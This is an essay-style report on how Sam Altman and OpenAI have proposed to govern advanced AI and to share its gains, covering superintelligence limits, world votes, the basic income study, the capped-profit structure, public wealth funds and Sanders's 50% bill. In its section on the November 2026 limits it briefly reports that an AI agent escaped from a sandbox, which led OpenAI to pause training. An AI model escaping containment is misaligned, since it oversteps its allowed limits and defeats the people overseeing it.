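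In August 2026, Altman warned that a handful of companies or people might end up controlling AI. "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future," he told the podcaster David Senra (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). He thought fear of AI could itself lead to such concentrated control, because frightened people would want to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". Wheatley took this as a dig at Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, who wants more government regulation, and concluded that Altman opposes more regulation.

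Altman's quoted words don't go quite that far, and a month later he urged the UN Security Council to get countries to adopt shared standards for the most advanced AI. But he was more suspicious of strong safety controls than in May 2023, when he wanted international inspectors. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* likewise says that governments, as well as companies and individuals, should not concentrate power. That worry is reasonable, since an agency able to stop any AI project in the world would be very powerful. But somebody has to enforce whatever rules the citizens make, and Altman has not explained who could do it without that kind of power.

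### The limits proposed in November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, in which they called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that AI companies would agree on a series of thresholds and would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

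The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. To track progress, OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) points out that OpenAI calculates its published scores on its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity scores are also hard to compare between companies.

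Altman and Brockman did not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or propose a penalty for breaking the rules. They wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, which in principle gives the public the most important decision, but they proposed no vote or other way to make it. Faisal also found no mention of a role for government, although Amodei had published detailed proposals for legislation hours earlier.

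Altman and Brockman co-wrote both the 2023 post and the 2026 proposal. In 2023 they suggested limiting the speed of AI progress and having an international authority inspect the companies. The 2026 proposal would also limit how capable AI may become, but it has no inspector, so as it stands the companies would police themselves.

OpenAI has some evidence that it would hold back. In September 2026 it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running AI safely. Altman and Brockman wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", and they want shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind. This is a good argument for rules that bind everybody, but not for leaving out governments, since only they could bind a company that refused to join.

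### Conventions, majorities and a world electorate

None of these proposals meets Lepore's standard. She argues that legislatures write laws, but the people should write the constitutions that govern governments. They do this by electing delegates to a convention and deciding whether to ratify what the delegates propose, and they must be able to amend it afterwards. In 2017, while considering a run for governor of California, Altman published a manifesto calling for a "new social contract". Lepore agrees that one is needed but says that Altman "doesn't get to write it".

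She cites history as evidence that ordinary people can do this work. Between 1776 and 1787, 13 American states adopted at least 20 constitutions, and some 30,000 men served as delegates. Since 1789 Americans have ratified nearly 7,000 of the more than 10,000 amendments proposed to state constitutions. OpenAI's 2025 survey falls short by that standard, because OpenAI recruited the participants itself and nobody outside the company ratified the new rules.

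Lepore is more convincing about what would make rules legitimate than about how to get them. She notes that no state has held a full convention since 1986 and that amending the federal Constitution has become practically impossible. Her conventions would also be American, whereas Altman spoke of "wide swaths of the world". And many useful rules don't need a convention. Few people would dispute Congress's authority to require safety tests for AI, for example. Her case is strongest if AI changes who holds power over everyone else, which is the danger Altman described in 2016.

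In the spring of 2023, Altman told an audience in San Francisco that one way to choose an AI's values would be to gather "as much of humanity as we can" and reach a consensus. Another would be for Jack Kornfield, the Buddhist teacher sharing the stage with him, to write ten pages of values. Neither idea was well received. One listener told Altman afterwards that he had persuaded them OpenAI would not be making these decisions, but that they were now "more nervous" because he would "let the world make these decisions, and I don't want that". Altman recounted the exchange in New York Magazine's *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023).

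The listener had a point, because countries differ sharply over women's rights and gay rights, two subjects on OpenAI's list of questions for its grant teams, and a worldwide majority might choose rules that many people would find oppressive. Even in small groups, the Collective Dialogues team always found a few participants who thought it wrong to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions, and majority voting overrode them.

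The usual way to limit majority rule is to put some rights beyond a majority's reach, as many constitutions do. The May 2023 post similarly proposed setting wide bounds and letting each user control the AI within them. This works fairly well for what a chatbot tells one person in private, but it can't settle whether to build superintelligence, because everyone has to live with the same decision.

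A worldwide vote would also be hard to run. Organisers would have to stop people from voting twice. Altman co-founded a possible solution, Worldcoin, which scans people's irises to tell humans from machines and, according to The New Atlantis, was meant partly for "future governance". But an iris scan can't make a vote free in a country that jails dissidents. Language is another obstacle. One of OpenAI's grant teams, from the Philippine news site Rappler, found that speech-recognition software handled major Filipino languages poorly, which made participants' speech hard to transcribe. The New Atlantis adds that deliberation is slow, a serious drawback when the technology changes within months.

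In 2000 ICANN, which Altman held up as an example in 2024, tried something close to his 2016 plan by letting internet users around the world elect five of its directors. Only about 34,000 people voted, out of several hundred million online, and ICANN soon abandoned the elections. The experiment showed that an organisation can hold a worldwide vote for part of its board. It also suggests that few people would vote unless they believed the result would affect them, though they may believe this more readily about AGI than about internet addresses.

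Altman has since wondered whether AI could make it practical to consult everyone. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan that an AI president could "talk to every person on Earth", learn their preferences in depth and then optimize for all of them together. Lepore asks whether this would be tyranny, because companies would own the machine and the public would have no say over its rules. People who disliked its decisions would also be unable to vote it out.

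## How the benefits of AI were to be shared

In 2016 Altman could say roughly how much money people would need once robots did the work, but not where it would come from. He and OpenAI have since tried or proposed several ways to share the gains from AI, and for most of them they have said where the money would come from.

| Scheme | Source of the money or access | Who receives it | Who decides | State in December 2026 |
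|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income study, 2016 | Donors, including Altman and OpenAI | 1,000 Americans on low incomes | Researchers | Finished |
| Capped profit, 2019 | Investors' returns above a limit | The nonprofit | The nonprofit's directors | Abolished in 2025 |
| Tax on companies and land, 2021 | Large companies and landowners | American adults | Congress | Never enacted |
| Shares of computing power, 2024 | AI companies' computers | Everyone | Not specified | An idea only |
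| OpenAI Foundation's stake, 2025 | About 22.5% of OpenAI's shares | Charities and research | The Foundation's directors | Grants have begun |
| Public wealth fund, 2026 | Probably shares given by AI companies | Americans | The US government | Under discussion |
| Sanders's bill, 2026 | Half the shares of large AI companies | Americans | A federal commission and Congress | Introduced, not passed |

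### The basic income study

The study that Y Combinator's research arm was preparing in 2016 took eight years to produce its main results. The research arm became a separate nonprofit, OpenResearch, where Elizabeth Rhodes directed the work. After a small pilot in Oakland, California, her team recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois whose household incomes were at most three times the federal poverty line. It randomly chose 1,000 of them to receive $1,000 a month for three years, starting in late 2020, to spend as they liked. The other 2,000 got $50 a month and were the comparison group. Those payments add up to about $40 million. Altman gave about $14 million towards the study and OpenAI gave $10 million.

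The economist Eva Vivalt, Rhodes and their co-authors published the findings on work in July 2024. Recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour market. Their incomes, excluding the payments, were about $1,500 a year lower. They spent roughly $310 a month more, largely on food, rent and transport. Their stress fell and their mental health improved in the first year, but these effects had faded by the second, and the researchers found no lasting gain in physical health.

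People who received $12,000 a year gave up about $1,500 of other income, so they still came out well ahead. This is decent evidence that a modest payment doesn't make most people stop working, but weak evidence about life after AGI, because the recipients and everyone around them could still earn wages. The study also couldn't test Altman's hope of freeing the one person in a million who might create the next Apple, because the chance that its 1,000 recipients included such a person was about one in a thousand.

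Donors paid for the entire basic income study, but donations could not fund a national scheme. Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 342 million US residents would cost $4.1 trillion a year.

### From capped profits to ordinary shares

In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary and limited what its investors could earn, so that any excess could be used to share the benefits of AI. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later ones. A first investor who put in $10 million could get back at most $1 billion. If the investment would otherwise have returned $5 billion, the remaining $4 billion would go to the nonprofit, whose directors would decide how to use it for humanity.

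Under the cap, investors would keep nearly everything if OpenAI became an ordinary successful company, but most of the excess would go to the nonprofit if AGI made the company more valuable than any in history. The limit was already high, and The Economist reported in 2023 that it would rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling about every four years. There is no public record of the nonprofit ever receiving money through the cap, which is unsurprising because OpenAI was losing billions.

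In May 2025 Altman told employees that the cap on investors' returns had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many good AGI companies. The restructuring that October removed the cap. Investors now hold ordinary shares, and the Foundation has its own shares and the warrant for more.

Whether this is better for the public depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. The Foundation now gains whenever the share price rises, without waiting for investors to reach a limit. At the $852 billion valuation, its 22.5% stake is worth about $192 billion on paper. But if an early investment of $10 million eventually grew to $100 billion, the investor would now keep all of it, whereas the original cap would have given the nonprofit $99 billion. OpenAI gave up the part of the arrangement that would have mattered most if AGI turned out to be as lucrative as its founders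 expected. The warrant restores some of it, but only after a very large rise in the share price.

The Foundation has spent only a small part of this wealth. On the day of the restructuring it committed $25 billion to health research and to protecting society from AI's risks, without giving a deadline. In December 2025 it announced grants of $40.5 million to 208 American nonprofits, an average of about $195,000 each. The following March it said it expected to put at least $1 billion into its programmes over the next year. That is about half of one per cent of what its shares are worth, though it would be a large sum for almost any charity. The Foundation has a fair reason to go slowly, because its wealth is in shares of a company that has not yet listed on a stock market, but its directors alone choose the causes and the pace.

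### Taxing wealth or handing out computing power

In March 2021 Altman published "Moore's Law for Everything", an essay named after the observation that computer chips of the same power keep getting cheaper. He expected AI to lower the price of most goods and services in the same way, by making labour cheap. Wealth would then come mainly from companies and land, so he proposed taxing those instead of work.

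Every company above a certain size would give 2.5% of its market value each year, in shares, to an "American Equity Fund". Owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value in cash. The fund would distribute the cash and shares to every citizen over 18. Altman valued American companies at $50 trillion and private land at $30 trillion, and assumed that both would double within ten years. A 2.5% tax on $160 trillion would raise $4 trillion. He assumed the tax would lower those values by about 15%, which leaves $3.4 trillion, or about $13,500 a year for each of 250 million adults.

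This proposal, which Congress has never adopted, is the most complete answer Altman has given to the question he left open in 2016. It specifies who pays, who collects and roughly how much, and it would put elected politicians in control. Its main weakness is that the figures depend on a decade of growth and on landowners accepting a large new annual charge.

By 2024 Altman was more interested in giving people AI itself. In May of that year he suggested on the *All-In* podcast that everyone might get a share of the computing power behind a future model, GPT-7, which they could use, resell or donate to something like cancer research. In 2025 he told the podcaster Theo Von that the world could divide part of its AI output equally among all 8 billion people. He still liked basic income, but thought people would also want some part in shaping the future.

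The idea is attractive because it covers the whole world and because a share of computing power would keep its value if computing became the scarcest resource in the economy. But someone without a reliable internet connection could only sell their share, probably to a company that already had plenty, and would then have a basic income that varied with the price of computing. Altman has not explained who would make AI companies give up the capacity, or who would distribute it.

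### The public wealth fund

In April 2026, OpenAI returned to the question of ownership in a 13-page paper on economic policy. The paper proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen, including people with no investments, "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". The publicly owned fund could buy shares in AI companies and in other businesses that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. Gardels quotes the full passage in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*.

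The passage leaves the most important detail to later talks between policymakers and AI companies, who would "determine how to best seed the Fund". Gardels fills the gap with the 2.5% company tax that Altman had proposed earlier, while Semafor describes a fund of "donated equity" rather than a tax. The paper discusses taxes elsewhere, including on automation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the web page that accompanies the paper, calls the company's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". OpenAI offered research grants of up to $100,000 to people who wanted to develop the ideas, and it had received more than 400 responses by June.

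Altman had been making a more specific offer in private. He first suggested a government stake to the Trump administration in early 2025, and NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* revealed the talks in mid-2026. According to Semafor's source, he imagined a cross between the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend, and Trump Accounts, investment accounts that the federal government set up for American children.

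President Trump liked the idea, and told reporters in June 2026 that it "almost becomes a partnership with the American public", as Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported. His officials had not settled on a form. *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund, a government-owned investment fund. The choice matters because Trump Accounts are for children, and money in them would do little for an adult who had lost a job to AI.

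### What a 5% stake would be worth

On 2 July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of its shares. Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to contribute the same proportion to an Alaska-style fund, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would do so. The talks were at an early stage, and a deal might need an act of Congress. Neither OpenAI nor the White House had announced a deal by early December.

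At the $852 billion valuation, 5% of OpenAI is worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 in shares for each US resident. A fund that paid out 5% of its value each year would send each person about $6, compared with the $1,000 that Alaska's fund paid each resident in 2025. Adding 5% of Anthropic, which Deutscher put at $48.25 billion, would raise the value of the shares to about $265 a person.

OpenAI would donate the shares, so the government would pay nothing for them (The Next Web, 2026). If OpenAI issued new shares, however, existing owners' stakes would shrink. The Foundation's would fall from 22.5% to about 21.4%, a loss of nearly $10 billion at the same valuation. A charity meant to benefit all of humanity would therefore pay for part of a gift to Americans. If the $42.6 billion were instead divided among the world's population, each person would get about $5. It is natural for a US government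 fund to pay Americans first, but the "wide swaths of the world" in Altman's 2016 remark would get nothing from it.

The terms reported so far would give the public a small investment and no say in how OpenAI runs its business. Neither side has said whether the stake would carry votes. Even if it did, the Foundation would still appoint OpenAI's directors, so the government would need some special right to have much influence. It has one at U.S. Steel, where a "golden share" lets it veto plant closures and certain other decisions. Deutscher reported that it was unclear whether officials would ask AI companies for anything similar.

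### The case for the stake and the case against it

Altman argues that a financial stake is the best way to let the public share in AI's success. The strongest evidence for this is Intel, the chipmaker in which the government took a 9.9% stake in August 2025. Its shares had risen by nearly 400% by the following July, though Axios notes that chip stocks in general had done well. A similar rise in OpenAI's shares would turn $125 into about $625.

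Some investors who spoke to Axios thought the offer looked like a publicity stunt, and one, who had money in both OpenAI and Anthropic, called it a "political move" to win favour with the administration. Trump said something close to the first point when he predicted that if Americans benefited from AI, "they're going to like it better". At $125 a person, the gift would probably do more for OpenAI's reputation than for anyone's living standards. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, a blog post on the proposal, argues that 5% is either a share of hype or far too little to cover the damage AI could do.

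The worry about favour is more serious, because the government also decides when OpenAI can release its best models. Six days before the report of the stake, OpenAI had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Altman had pitched the stake to officials including Lutnick, who had reportedly warned him not to release the model without approval. A government that owned part of OpenAI would lose money whenever it held back a profitable model. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) adds that the government would have a reason to want the company to grow, since 2% of a $3 trillion company is $60 billion. Having every large developer contribute would stop officials from favouring OpenAI over Anthropic, but they could still favour both over a newcomer. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, warns of such perverse incentives when a government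 is also a shareholder.

Critics also ask why the government doesn't simply tax AI companies. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, put it as "JUST. TAX. THEM." The usual tax, on profits, would raise nothing from OpenAI for now. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites internal projections that the company will lose $14 billion in 2026. The best reason to prefer shares to a tax is that they have value before a company makes a profit.

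In 2021, Altman had already proposed a tax that would give the public much more than a donated stake in OpenAI. Companies would pay the tax in shares. At 2.5% a year, the government would collect about 5% of OpenAI in two years, and more after that. The tax would also apply to companies unwilling to donate shares. A donated stake might need an act of Congress too, so it isn't obviously easier to achieve.

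### Sanders's 50%

Senator Bernie Sanders wants to take ten times as much and make it compulsory. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in June 2026, would impose a one-time tax on companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI, including AI chipmakers. Each would issue enough new shares to give a federal fund half of the company. In the bill, Sanders justifies the tax by describing AI as a public resource built from humanity's books, art, code and ideas.

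*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, estimates that the fund would start at $7 trillion and that paying out 5% a year would give everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, but the first cheques could be much smaller unless the fund chose to sell some of its shares. Under the bill, no payment shall require the fund to sell shares, and many AI companies pay small dividends or none.

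Unlike the 5% proposal, the bill is explicit about how the fund's shares would be voted. A seven-member commission would use them to elect as many directors as it could to each company's board. Those directors could put workers' welfare and public safety ahead of profit. The president would appoint the commissioners, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to the same party. The commission would have to publish its votes at least quarterly.

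The bill could give the fund more influence over OpenAI than a half stake suggests, because it requires each company to hand over shares of every class in proportion. Read literally, that includes the Class N stock through which the Foundation appoints the company's directors. The fund and the Foundation would then each hold half of that stock, and it isn't clear which would prevail if they disagreed. Of these schemes, this one comes closest to giving voters power over OpenAI, but only American voters would have it, and only indirectly, through politicians who choose the commissioners, who in turn choose directors.

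Opponents see danger in the same power. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the plan nationalization and said it would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. The fear is reasonable, because the government would own half of the country's AI industry while also regulating it. The president could remove the commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, which would give them some protection. The bill also forbids using the fund to rescue a failing AI company, which partly addresses Lichtenberg's complaint that a public stake in loss-making firms amounts to a bailout.

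Altman asked to meet Sanders that June, and they talked for nearly an hour. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting* that Altman said he too wanted the public to own shares in AI companies but couldn't support a 50% stake. Sanders wanted 50% so that the public would have decision-making power, and his spokesperson said Altman did not commit to it.
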